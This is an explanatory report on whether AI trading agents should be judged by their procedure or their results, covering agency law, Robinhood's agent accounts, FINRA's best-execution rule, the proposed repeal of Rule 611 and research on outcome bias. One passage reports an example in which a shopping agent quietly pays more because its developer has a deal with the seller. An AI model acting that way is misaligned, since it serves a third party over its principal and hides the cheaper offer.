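# Process and Outcome Standards for Judging AI Agents That Act for Principals

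## Two ways of judging an agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. While a chatbot can answer a question about shares, an agent can also place the order. The person or organisation it acts for is the principal, the term lawyers and economists use for anyone who gives a task to someone else, as a client does to a stockbroker. People and firms now use AI agents to trade, shop and negotiate, and someone then has to judge whether the agent did the job well.

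One way to judge an agent is to look at its procedure: what it checked, what it compared, and why it acted when it did. US securities law takes roughly this approach to brokers' duty of best execution, which requires them to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available for a customer's order. The other way is to look at what the principal got, as a customer mostly does when opening a trading app in the evening.

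The example throughout is a principal who tells an AI agent to sell 10,000 shares at about $50 within the day and gives no further instructions.

### Why the judgment comes afterwards

That order leaves nearly every detail unspecified, including how far below $50 the price may fall before the agent should stop selling, whether to send one large order or sixty small ones, and whether to wait if the price starts to climb at noon. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this problem under-specification and observe that computer scientists and lawyers both struggle with it. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, deals with it through implied authority. Under this rule, an agent may do what it reasonably understands the task to require. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and allows the agent to spend up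 to $100. The agent finds the US Postal Service at $75 and UPS at $95, and picks UPS because the mail has been unreliable lately. They think the law would probably treat the more expensive choice as reasonable and authorised.

A principal who watched every step could settle such questions as they came up, but would gain very little by delegating. In the share sale, the principal could hardly watch every step, because the agent may send dozens of orders in a few hours, each in response to prices that last for seconds, while the principal is at work. So the principal judges later, with less information than the agent had.

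Another of Riedl and Desai's examples shows how little a principal may learn from the outcome. A user asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within the limit and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which is the obligation to act in the principal's interest rather than one's own or a third party's. But the receipt looks fine, so the user has no obvious reason to complain. The seller of the 10,000 shares is in much the same position, because the evening statement lists the prices the agent accepted and leaves out the ones it passed up. Checking on an agent takes time and money, which legal theorists count among "agency costs", and some principals will reasonably decide not to do it.

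### Where the two standards give different verdicts

A process standard judges an agent by how it decided and acted, given what it could have known at the time. An outcome standard judges an agent by the result the principal received. For example, bad news about the company that breaks at 2 p.m. has no bearing on whether the agent was careless at 11 a.m., but it greatly affects what the principal got.

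Procedure can be sound or unsound and the result good or bad, which gives four cases for the share sale:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound procedure** | The agent checks how heavily the share trades, sells in small lots through the day and gets slightly over $50. It passes both standards. | The agent follows the same plan, but at 2 p.m. the company's finance chief resigns and the remaining shares fetch far less. It passes the process standard and fails the outcome standard. |
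| **Unsound procedure** | The agent sends the whole order at once without looking at the market. A large buyer happens to be there and pays over $50. It fails the process standard and passes the outcome standard. | The agent sends the same blind order, finds few buyers and drives the price down as it sells. It fails both standards. |

The choice between the standards matters only for orders that end in the top right or bottom left cell. When an agent sells carefully but bad news lowers the price, the principal loses money and has no complaint under a process standard. A principal whose agent sells carelessly but happens to find a large buyer loses nothing, though the agent may well sell the same way tomorrow.

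Luck often explains both of these cells, but a procedure can also look careful and still be poor. Suppose the agent always sells equal lots on the half hour, as its written policy requires, and other traders have learned to expect the sales. The agent then loses money because it follows the policy. An agent can also depart from accepted procedure and do well because it has found a better method that no one has written down. A single order gives the principal almost no way to tell these cases from luck. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a long run of orders makes them easier to tell apart.

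The labels in the table also take work to apply. The principal needs a benchmark price or result to judge whether a result is good. The same sale can look poor against the morning's price and respectable against the day's average. Someone judging whether a procedure is sound needs an idea of what a careful seller does and a record of what this seller did.

### Three uses of a standard

People use a standard when they train a model, when they supervise a running system, and when they argue about who pays for a loss. A different party is responsible for failure in each case.

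In training, a standard works as a score. Riedl and Desai describe the usual method for language models: a second model, trained for instance on human judgements, rates the outputs, and the developer uses the ratings to make poorly rated responses less frequent. For a trading agent, the developer could rate the steps or the final price. The model is accountable for a bad score only in that training changes it. The developer, or anyone who trains the model further, is responsible for choosing the score. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers, published a post on AI agents that InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates to 27 January. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents for trade execution among the types it has observed. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents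 trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA warns that poorly tuned reward functions (the formulas that produce the training score) could push agents towards decisions that harm investors or markets.

Supervision happens while the agent works. Suppose the agent has sold 3,000 of the 10,000 shares by 11 a.m. The final result does not exist yet, so a supervisor can judge the agent only by its conduct and some interim prices. At this stage the standard can apply in practice to the software itself, because the supervisor can pause it, cut its limits or disconnect it. The supervisor may be the principal, staff at the firm that runs the agent, or another program. Stopping early matters more in share trading than in shopping. Riedl and Desai point out that a bank can often reverse a mistaken card purchase through a chargeback, and a seller of shares has no such routine remedy.

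Legal liability comes last, after a loss, and it is where AI agents differ most from human ones. In the courier example, Riedl and Desai say that a human agent who spent $150 against a limit of $100 might have to pay the extra $50. A software agent owns no assets and has no legal personality, so a court cannot order it to pay a debt or hold it to a duty. The prospect of financial and even criminal penalties helps keep human agents within their authority, but Riedl and Desai note that software faces no such penalties. Any liability must therefore fall on a person or a company. The developer that trained the model, the deployer that put it to work and the broker that handled the orders could each be liable. If none of them is, the principal bears the loss.

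Riedl and Desai regard the liability of developers and deployers as unsettled, but they expect courts to borrow from agency law and think good practice could protect a firm. As precedent, they cite the jeweller Tiffany's lawsuit against eBay over fake goods sold on its site. eBay was then spending almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including work against counterfeits, and they attribute its win to the system it had built. This amounts to a process standard for the company, because eBay's precautions counted in its favour even though counterfeits reached buyers.

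The three uses need not share a standard. A court could award damages only if the agent's procedure was careless, while the developer trained the agent on sale prices alone. The agent would then enter the market without having been trained to follow a careful procedure, which is what the court would examine.

### Agent accounts at Robinhood

Small investors in the United States have faced this problem since 27 May 2026, when Robinhood (2026), a brokerage app, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to it. The customer opens a separate account, puts money in and links an agent from another company. The agent can then trade without approval for each order. The customer gets a notification of every trade, a live activity feed and a profit-and-loss figure, and can disconnect the agent with a tap. Customers can use the feed to help judge the agent's process and the profit-and-loss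 figure to help judge its outcomes. According to The Information, some customers were soon comparing an agent's performance with their own or setting several agents against one another, which are both simple ways of judging by outcome.

In the disclosures under the announcement, Robinhood says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders and is responsible for reviewing the account's activity, monitoring positions and making sure that the agent works as intended. The person who delegated the job therefore has to supervise it, even though Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". However, Robinhood also says that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent then did, so the firm must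 have access to some record of both.

Customers took up the accounts quickly. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July, compared with 27.7 million customers overall. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) said that over 150,000 customers had opened one. A month later its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that the accounts held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's record of the call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is very roughly $1,700 per customer, which fits The Information's report that most people were experimenting and had not moved their main savings.

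On 23 June 2026, within a month of the launch, a group of House Democrats wrote to ask about the legal position. They addressed the letter to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) names eight signatories, led by Foster and Brad Sherman. The letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) contains 13 questions. The sixth is whether a customer's use of a third-party agent would "alter, limit, or absolve the broker-dealer of any obligations", including best execution, record-keeping, supervision and Regulation Best Interest, the SEC rule that brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Other questions cover what liability developers bear, when they would have to register as brokers or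 advisers, and whether they or their agents must act in the user's best interest.

Best execution is a difficult case because the agent and the broker make different decisions. In the share sale, the agent decides when to sell and how to split the sale into orders, and the broker decides where to send each order. The broker could get an excellent price for each of sixty small orders even though the agent placed them all in the worst hour of the day. If the broker's duty covers only the orders as it receives them, no one is accountable for the timing. Best-interest duties raise a similar difficulty because they depend on a recommendation from the broker. Robinhood classes the agent account as "self-directed" in its *Agentic Trading overview*, but says in its launch disclosures that the product works differently from traditional self-directed investing.

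The lawmakers asked for written answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a 13 August post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public response, and none appears to have followed by early December. The silence may not mean much because, as the post points out, the letter lacked the force of a subpoena, it came from members of the minority party, and agencies often answer such letters privately or not at all.

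Existing statements settle part of the matter. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) reports that the SEC and FINRA have each said a registered firm's obligations stay the same when it uses generative AI to produce recommendations and advice for retail investors. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reports that FINRA had not started any formal rulemaking specific to AI as of July 2026. In a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins gave his own views, not the Commission's, and said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". The word "outcomes" suggests an outcome standard, but one word in a speech is weak evidence that he meant to choose one. The blog objects that the principle covers a broker that builds its own agent but does not clearly cover the Robinhood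 arrangement. There the broker supplies the account, a developer supplies the model, and the customer connects the two, so it is unclear which of them deployed the tool.

Robinhood has since made that question a little easier to answer for customers who use the agents inside its own app, which it announced in September. The customer picks a model from OpenAI or another laboratory, and Robinhood handles the connection. By default the customer must approve each trade, but can switch this requirement off. By the October call, Tenev was describing agent trading in the app as already available. Because Robinhood offers and hosts these agents and sets their default controls, it has a much weaker claim that they belong to somebody else.

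## How the duty of best execution works

A broker who sells shares for a customer is the customer's legal agent, and so must act in the customer's interest and take reasonable care over the terms. Best execution applies this duty to the handling of orders. US brokers have had a written rule on it since 1968, which is now FINRA Rule 5310. Courts and the SEC have also read the duty into the antifraud provisions of the securities laws, so a broker would still owe it even if FINRA had no rule.

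### Reasonable diligence

Under FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a broker must "use reasonable diligence to ascertain the best market for the subject security". The broker must then trade there "so that the resultant price" is as good for the customer as market conditions allow. Best execution is mostly a process standard, and people often cite it as a model of one, but the rule's central sentence covers both the broker's conduct and an outcome, the price the customer gets.

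Rule 5310 lists five factors that bear on whether a broker was diligent:

- the character of the market for the security, including its price, its volatility and how easily it trades
- the size and type of the transaction
- the number of markets the broker checked
- how accessible the quoted prices were
- the terms and conditions of the order, as the customer communicated them

The list is not exhaustive, and FINRA applies it to the facts of each case. In the sale of 10,000 shares at about $50, a broker who checked only one market would probably look careless if the shares traded actively on a dozen. The broker might have a good defence if the other markets showed prices for only 100 shares at a time, or if the customer had asked for an immediate sale.

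A broker has more procedural duties when a security has few quotations, which is also when a customer would find it hardest to tell a good price from a bad one. The broker must have written procedures for working out which market is best, and must document that it followed them. It should look at other data, such as earlier trades, and should generally ask other firms for quotations.

A broker also cannot transfer the duty to another firm. It may send its orders to a second broker and rely on that broker's checks, but only if the second broker fully discloses the statistics and reasoning behind those checks and the first broker periodically examines the method and the results. FINRA's *Best Execution* (2026), a notice to its member firms, adds that a broker violates the duty if it sends all its orders to another firm without independently reviewing execution quality.

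### Checking each order or checking every quarter

A retail broker may handle many thousands of small orders a day, too many for a person to sensibly investigate each one. Rule 5310 therefore lets brokers either review execution quality order by order or carry out a "regular and rigorous review", which is a periodic comparison of their results with those available elsewhere. Brokers that choose the periodic review must do it at least once a quarter, separately for each security and each type of order. For example, they review market orders, which are instructions to trade at the best price now available, separately from limit orders, which set the worst price the customer will accept.

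Brokers can't always rely on periodic review alone. In earlier guidance, FINRA said it may not be enough for larger orders. FINRA has also called for order-by-order analysis when a broker "internalizes" an order, meaning it fills the order from its own inventory. A broker that buys its customer's shares for itself gains when the customer gets a lower price, and a three-month average could hide many poor trades.

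In the periodic review, the broker must also consider markets it doesn't already use. If it finds material differences in execution quality between markets, it must change where it sends orders or justify not doing so. Rule 5310 gives no numerical threshold for a material difference.

One of the eight factors in the comparison is the existence of payment for order flow, which is money a trading firm pays a broker for sending it customers' orders, because the firm expects to profit by trading against them. This gives the broker a reason to choose the firm that pays it most, even if another firm would give customers better prices. Rule 5310 does not ban these payments, and it requires brokers to consider them without explaining how. Under FINRA's guidance, the payments may not interfere with best execution, and brokers may not take them into account when analysing the quality of a market. A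 generous payment therefore cannot count in a market's favour, although the rule's text alone could be read that way. The summary of the review factors in FINRA's 2026 notice lists the other seven and omits payment for order flow. The factor is most sensibly read as a warning to brokers about a conflict of interest.

### A quarterly review with invented figures

Suppose a broker's customers sold 2 million shares of one company through market orders during a quarter, at around $50 a share. The broker sent every order to Venue A and now compares the results with those available at Venue B. All figures are invented. "Price improvement" means the customer got more than the best quoted price when the order reached the venue, and "disimprovement" means the customer got less.

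| Factor | Venue A (current) | Venue B |
|---|---|---|
| Price improvement | 70% of shares, by 0.20 cents on average | 60% of shares, by 0.50 cents on average |
| Price disimprovement | 5% of shares, by 0.60 cents on average | 10% of shares, by 0.60 cents on average |
| Likelihood that limit orders execute | Outside this comparison, which covers market orders | Outside this comparison |
| Speed | 0.02 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
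| Size of execution | 98% of orders filled whole | 97% of orders filled whole |
| Transaction costs for the customer | None | None |
| Customer needs and expectations | Prompt sale at a good price | The same |
| Payment for order flow | 0.10 cents a share | None |

To compare prices, the broker multiplies each gain or loss by the fraction of trades it affected. At Venue A, customers gained 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 cents a share from improvement and lost 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 cents from disimprovement, for a net gain of 0.11 cents. At Venue B, the net gain is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24 cents. Across 2 million shares, customers got $2,200 more than the quoted prices at Venue A and could have got $4,800 more at Venue B.

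Venue B is better on price by $2,600 a quarter, although it gives twice as many customers a worse price than the quote. Venue A is an eighth of a second faster, but a customer selling from a phone will hardly notice that, and any harm from the delay should already show up in Venue B's prices. The broker would probably have to move at least some orders to Venue B or explain why it didn't.

One acceptable explanation might be that Venue B's figures come from other brokers' customers. If those customers sell 100 shares at a time and this broker's customers sell 800, Venue B might do worse with the larger orders. The broker could test this by sending a tenth of its orders there next quarter. But it could not justify its choice by citing the $2,000 that Venue A paid it for the orders.

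The example also shows that this kind of review covers little of an AI agent's work. A customer whose agent sold 10,000 shares would have received, on average, $13 more at Venue B. If the agent sold them all during an hour when the price was 10 cents below the day's average, the customer would have received $1,000 less than at that average price. The review would miss this loss because it compares each trade with the quoted price when the order arrived.

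### How results count under the rule

Rule 5310 ties the duty to "prevailing market conditions", so the broker's price is compared with the prices available at the time. If a company's finance chief resigns after the trade and the shares fall, the broker is not responsible for the fall. One poor price does not prove a breach either, because the broker may have searched diligently and still missed a better one.

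Results matter more over many orders, where they are used to test the broker's procedures. A broker could follow excellent written procedures exactly, and the quarterly comparison might still show that its customers did worse than they would have elsewhere. The broker must then act on that finding, and FINRA judges its response. Rule 5310 does not require the broker to pay customers the difference, and a reasoned decision to keep the current venue can satisfy the rule.

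This combination works for brokers partly because they handle so many similar orders. A principal who asks an agent to sell one block of shares has only one sale to judge and cannot average results over a quarter. How far outcome data can support such comparisons is a separate measurement problem.

### When an agent takes over the timing

US brokers must try to execute a "held" order at once, while a customer who places a "not held" order leaves the time and price to the broker's judgement. According to FINRA, a broker with a not-held order has a clear responsibility to seek the best fill, given the terms agreed with the customer and market conditions.

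If a principal told a human broker to sell the 10,000 shares at any time that day, this would normally be a not-held order, and the broker would owe a duty over the timing. If an AI agent instead splits the sale into sixty held orders, the broker does not owe that duty and only has to handle each order promptly and well.

An agent could narrow the broker's duty further by choosing the venue. When a customer gives an unsolicited instruction to send an order to a particular market, Rule 5310 excuses the broker from looking for a better one. The rule does not address instructions from a customer's software. A broker could fairly argue that these count as the customer's own, because the customer connected the agent and authorised it to trade.

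FINRA has seen firms put blanket clauses in account agreements that treat customers' orders as not held, including orders from small investors who expect an immediate sale at the best price. It worries that such a clause could give a broker more freedom than its customers meant to give.

### The European version

Article 27 of MiFID II, the EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, places a similar duty on investment firms. They must take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result for their clients. This is stricter than the "all reasonable steps" required by the earlier directive, but firms still have a duty to take steps, not to guarantee a result. The considerations are much like FINRA's: price, costs, speed, the likelihood of execution and settlement, and the size and nature of the order.

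Article 27 defines the best result for retail clients by total consideration, which is the price of the shares plus all the costs the client pays for execution. A US broker has more room to argue that some other factor should decide. In the invented review, Venue B would win on total consideration by 0.13 cents a share. If Venue B charged the customer a fee of 0.20 cents a share, its advantage over the quoted price would shrink from 0.24 to 0.04 cents, and Venue A would win.

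European firms must also adopt an execution policy, obtain their clients' consent to it and monitor whether the policy works. A client can ask the firm to demonstrate that it executed an order in line with the policy. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/825 adds criteria for setting the policy and testing its effectiveness. The EU has a clearer outcome measure for retail orders than the United States, but clients can mainly ask for evidence that the firm followed its own policy.

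The EU has removed the conflict of interest that payment for order flow creates. A 2024 amendment to MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II, bans firms from receiving such payments for retail clients' orders. Member states where the practice already existed could exempt firms serving domestic clients until 30 June 2026.

### Rule 611 and the best displayed price

Since 2005, US share trading has also had a price rule that leaves much less to judgement. Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, the SEC's rules for linking the country's stock markets, restricts "trade-throughs", which are trades at a worse price than a protected quotation on another market. A protected quotation is the best price an exchange displays for a standard lot, usually 100 shares, provided others can trade against it immediately and automatically.

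Suppose one exchange displays a bid of $50.00 for 100 shares, and a buyer on another market will take 5,000 at $49.99. The second market should not let a seller trade at $49.99 while ignoring the $50.00 bid. The seller can trade with both buyers under one of the rule's nine exceptions, the intermarket sweep order, which sends 100 shares to the first exchange and the rest to the second at the same time. Another exception lets a market disregard quotations that changed within the previous second, because prices can move faster than markets can check them.

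Rule 611 is a process standard in its legal form, though it resembles an outcome standard because anyone with the right data can compare the trade with the quotation. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) explains that a trading venue must establish, maintain and enforce written policies and procedures "reasonably designed to prevent" trade-throughs. On that wording, one trade at a worse price is not automatically a breach.

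The protection is also fairly limited. It covers only the shares displayed at each exchange's best price, so most of a 10,000-share sale could fall outside it. It does not apply overnight, and it does not require a broker to look for a price better than the displayed one, as best execution may. The SEC said in 2005 that Rule 611 did not reduce the duty of best execution, and FINRA treats the rule as a minimum.

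### The proposal to repeal it

On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611 and a related restriction on quotations that match or cross those of other markets. It would rely instead on competition and brokers' existing duty of best execution. Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026) describes the change as removing a traditional backstop.

The SEC argues that markets have outgrown the rule. In 2005, eight exchanges traded the shares it covers, and many of the links between markets were slow. There are now 17 exchanges, with three more approved. Some commenters blame the rule for part of this growth. Brokers must take account of every exchange's best price, so they pay for connections and data even from exchanges where they would rarely choose to trade. The rule was also supposed to encourage traders to display their orders, yet more than half of US share volume now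 regularly trades away from exchanges.

Others complained to the SEC that Rule 611 hurts large investors. Someone selling a big block of shares may have to trade first against a small displayed order, which could alert fast traders that more shares are coming. A careful agent might accept a slightly worse price on the first 100 shares to protect the price of the other 9,900. The rule makes that choice difficult, but a diligence standard could allow it. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) expects repeal to give brokers more freedom to weigh speed, certainty, fees and market impact. Robinhood was among the firms that recommended full repeal before the SEC made its proposal.

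*The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, urged the SEC to keep the rule and argued that investors could bear the cost of repeal. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal. Five senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen, wrote that repeal would raise costs for retail investors. Cboe, which runs several exchanges, focused on what should follow a repeal and asked the SEC and the industry to work together to limit the effects on investors.

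According to Gayed, the SEC estimates that repeal would bring a total benefit of between $54.2 million and $77.0 million a year. The SEC expects no significant change in the average quality of execution for retail orders that can trade immediately, but accepts that some orders could get worse prices. The benefit is small for a market of this size, so the case for repeal depends heavily on whether best execution would protect customers without the repealed rule. That is hard to know in advance, because brokers have spent two decades building their systems around both rules.

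Repeal could also make best execution harder to check. A broker's prices are usually compared with the national best bid and offer, the highest displayed price from a buyer and the lowest from a seller. That benchmark would still exist, but Parker Poe warns that traders might have less incentive to display their orders, which would make it harder to rely on. A broker could then report the same price improvement as before against a worse benchmark.

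Comments closed on 17 August. In October Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading and markets, said staff were analysing more than 1,200 letters. Gayed reports that he later called a decision "a Q1 event in all likelihood", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Rule 611 remains in force.

### FINRA's questions about benchmarks and AI

FINRA responded to the SEC's proposal with Regulatory Notice 26-15, published on 24 July 2026 and open for comment until 25 September. FINRA said its preliminary view was that the text of Rule 5310 still works, and asked how it should update its guidance on the rule.

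FINRA asks whether the national best bid and offer will remain an important benchmark if the law no longer protects the quotations behind it. It suggests average prices over a short period as possible alternatives, including the volume-weighted average price, which gives more weight to prices at which more shares traded. It asks how firms judge their results at night, when there is no national best bid and offer. It also asks when a broker could properly trade at a price worse than the best one displayed.

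FINRA is also considering safe harbours, which are defined conduct that would automatically count as compliance. One example is execution under a documented method of regular and rigorous review. This would protect a broker for following a procedure, and could do so even if the procedure was mediocre. Another example is a large order that meets a specified benchmark. Here the broker would be protected for reaching a result, which could happen through luck despite carelessness, or because the broker had chosen an easy benchmark.

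Large investors' brokers already object to the current review factors. In a June 2025 letter that FINRA cites in the notice, the securities industry association SIFMA said that the factors may suit small retail orders but do not all suit large institutional ones, particularly those that an algorithm handles. An algorithm that sells 10,000 shares slowly will score badly on speed, even though the customer may have wanted a slow sale. FINRA asks whether its guidance should recognise other concerns, such as urgency or the risk of revealing a customer's plans to the market.

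FINRA asks whether a smart order router, a program that chooses a venue for each order, could count as an order-by-order review if it has best-execution logic built in. The same program would then choose the venue and review that choice. FINRA seems aware of this problem, since it also asks whether to require a periodic review of the combined results.

FINRA briefly asks whether firms use AI to handle, route or execute orders, how they use it or plan to, and whether they need guidance. It leaves a full treatment of the subject for another time. These questions cover only AI that brokers use themselves. FINRA comes closest to the problem of a customer's own agent when it asks how brokers see their duty for "parent" orders that someone splits into smaller "child" orders. But a broker serving a customer's AI agent may see only the child orders.

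## The case for judging the procedure

Supporters of process standards argue that fairness requires judging agents on what they could control. American law has long applied this principle to people who manage other people's money. Psychologists have also found that people struggle to ignore a decision's known outcome when they judge the decision.

### The rule against hindsight

A trustee holds and invests property for someone else's benefit. Most US states regulate how trustees invest through a version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law from 1994. Courts judge a trustee "in light of the facts and circumstances existing at the time" of the decision, under the Act's rule on hindsight as it appears in West Virginia Code's *Reviewing compliance*. The official comment in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Reviewing compliance* adds that "Trustees are not insurers", meaning that they pay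 for a loss only if a breach of duty caused it.

A sincere but careless trustee is still in breach, because a prudent trustee behaves as other trustees in a similar position would. The drafters' comments in the Maine Legislature's *117 LD 1618*, a bill to adopt the Act, compare this standard with the "reasonable person" of accident law.

*Estate of Janes*, which New York's highest court decided in 1997, shows how a trustee or executor can lose under such a rule. The court applied an older prudence standard that also excluded hindsight. A bank had kept 71% of an estate's share portfolio in Eastman Kodak while the price fell for years. The bank had to pay because the judges found that it had made no proper investment plan for the estate, disregarded its own guideline to take special care when one holding reached 20%, and carried out only routine reviews. They did not base their decision on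 the fall in price.

Under the modern Act, courts also consider the whole portfolio. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* cites *Carlson v. Wells*, in which Virginia's supreme court said that trustees may take measured risks and that one failed investment does not settle whether they acted prudently. The developer of an AI agent that splits a sale into sixty orders could similarly argue that the eleventh order may look foolish alone and still be part of a sensible plan.

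### Pension plans and company boards

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private pension plans in the United States. The people who run a plan must act with the care, skill, prudence and diligence that a prudent person familiar with such matters would use "under the circumstances then prevailing". Courts describe much of this duty as procedural prudence, and ask whether the plan's managers used appropriate methods to investigate an investment before making it.

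In *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), the managers of an employee stock plan relied on an expert's appraisal that was more than a year old when the plan bought shares from the company's chairman. A federal appeals court found that they had breached their duty despite the appraisal, because they had not checked whether its assumptions still held.

Results still affect what a careless manager owes, because ERISA requires managers to repay losses caused by a breach. A careless sale that happened to get a good price would be a breach with no loss to repay.

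Company directors get more protection under the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. Directors who stood to gain personally from the decision can't rely on the rule. Its defenders say that judges are poorly placed to second-guess business decisions, and that directors would avoid worthwhile risks if every failure led to damages.

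The best-known case in which directors lost this protection involved what looked like a good result. In 1980 Trans Union's board approved a sale of the company at $55 a share, when the shares had been trading below $40. The directors decided in about two hours, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and without any study of the company's value. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court held that they had been grossly negligent. Many company lawyers thought the ruling harsh, and Delaware soon let companies shield directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones.

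These rules demand different amounts of care. A trustee or pension manager must be reasonably careful, while Delaware courts usually intervene against a director only for gross negligence. Anyone who proposes a process standard for AI agents therefore has to specify how good the process must be. A more lenient standard makes more sense when the principal wanted the agent to take risks.

### Outcome bias

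*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) provides the classic evidence that people judge decisions unfairly after the fact. In its first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave that decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

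Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. They rated the rest equally, often because they remembered their earlier answers. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, even though their own ratings showed the bias.

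In another experiment, Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, because people judging a medical case might suspect that the physician knew something more. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and 40 participants rated his thinking on a scale from 30 to −30. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. Participants were also influenced by what he had missed. When he took the $200, his rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A principal who sees the share price climb after an agent has sold is in much the same position as those participants.

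The original study had only twenty students, but its finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people and showed each person only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, a larger gap than in the original. They caution against comparing the two gaps directly because the original students saw both endings.

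Most participants in the replication thought that outcomes *should* count. Only 44 said that outcomes probably or definitely should not count, and even they rated successful decisions higher. The students in the original study may have been unusual in seeing outcomes as irrelevant. A process standard could therefore strike many principals as wrong, and a firm that adopts one should expect complaints from customers who lost money through bad luck.

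Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant. Their participants knew everything the decision-maker knew, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. In ordinary life the judge often knows less, and a bad outcome is then fair evidence that the decision-maker overlooked something or knew of a danger. They think outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people who evaluate them. People can also learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. The strength of the argument for ignoring results therefore depends on how good the record is of what the agent knew.

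### Experiments on accountability

Other researchers have studied whether people decide better when they expect to answer for their procedure or for their results. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the early work, which mostly favoured procedure. People who had to justify how they reached a judgment often did better, while pressure over results tended to have side effects.

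In an influential 1996 study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people judge the attitudes of others. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites the study as evidence that accountability can improve calibration. When a person is well calibrated, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared accountability for outcomes to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without guidance on how to succeed.

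Later experiments found limits to the benefit. In three studies, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, had people make judgments from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple and each cue could be weighed separately, but not when the task was complex and the meaning of one cue depended on the others. Selling a large block of shares looks more like the complex kind, since heavy trading may be a reason to sell faster when the price is steady and a warning when it is falling. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit at all.

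The largest test favoured judging people by outcomes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone in the main experiment took the same 90-minute course on good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

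Half of the process score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in written justifications. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each justification was and how well it applied what the course taught.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives 75% to the correct answer on a yes-or-no question, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

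| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a justification that led the reader to update a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster scores 0.330 by putting 59% on the right answer and 0.277 by putting 63% on it. The gap was smaller for individual forecasters and only just statistically significant, but it was wider on questions that appeared later in the season. Chang and colleagues think that people held accountable for results were freer to experiment and learn. The process group was better at sharing knowledge. Its written explanations persuaded more readers to change their forecasts, and those changes usually made the forecasts more accurate.

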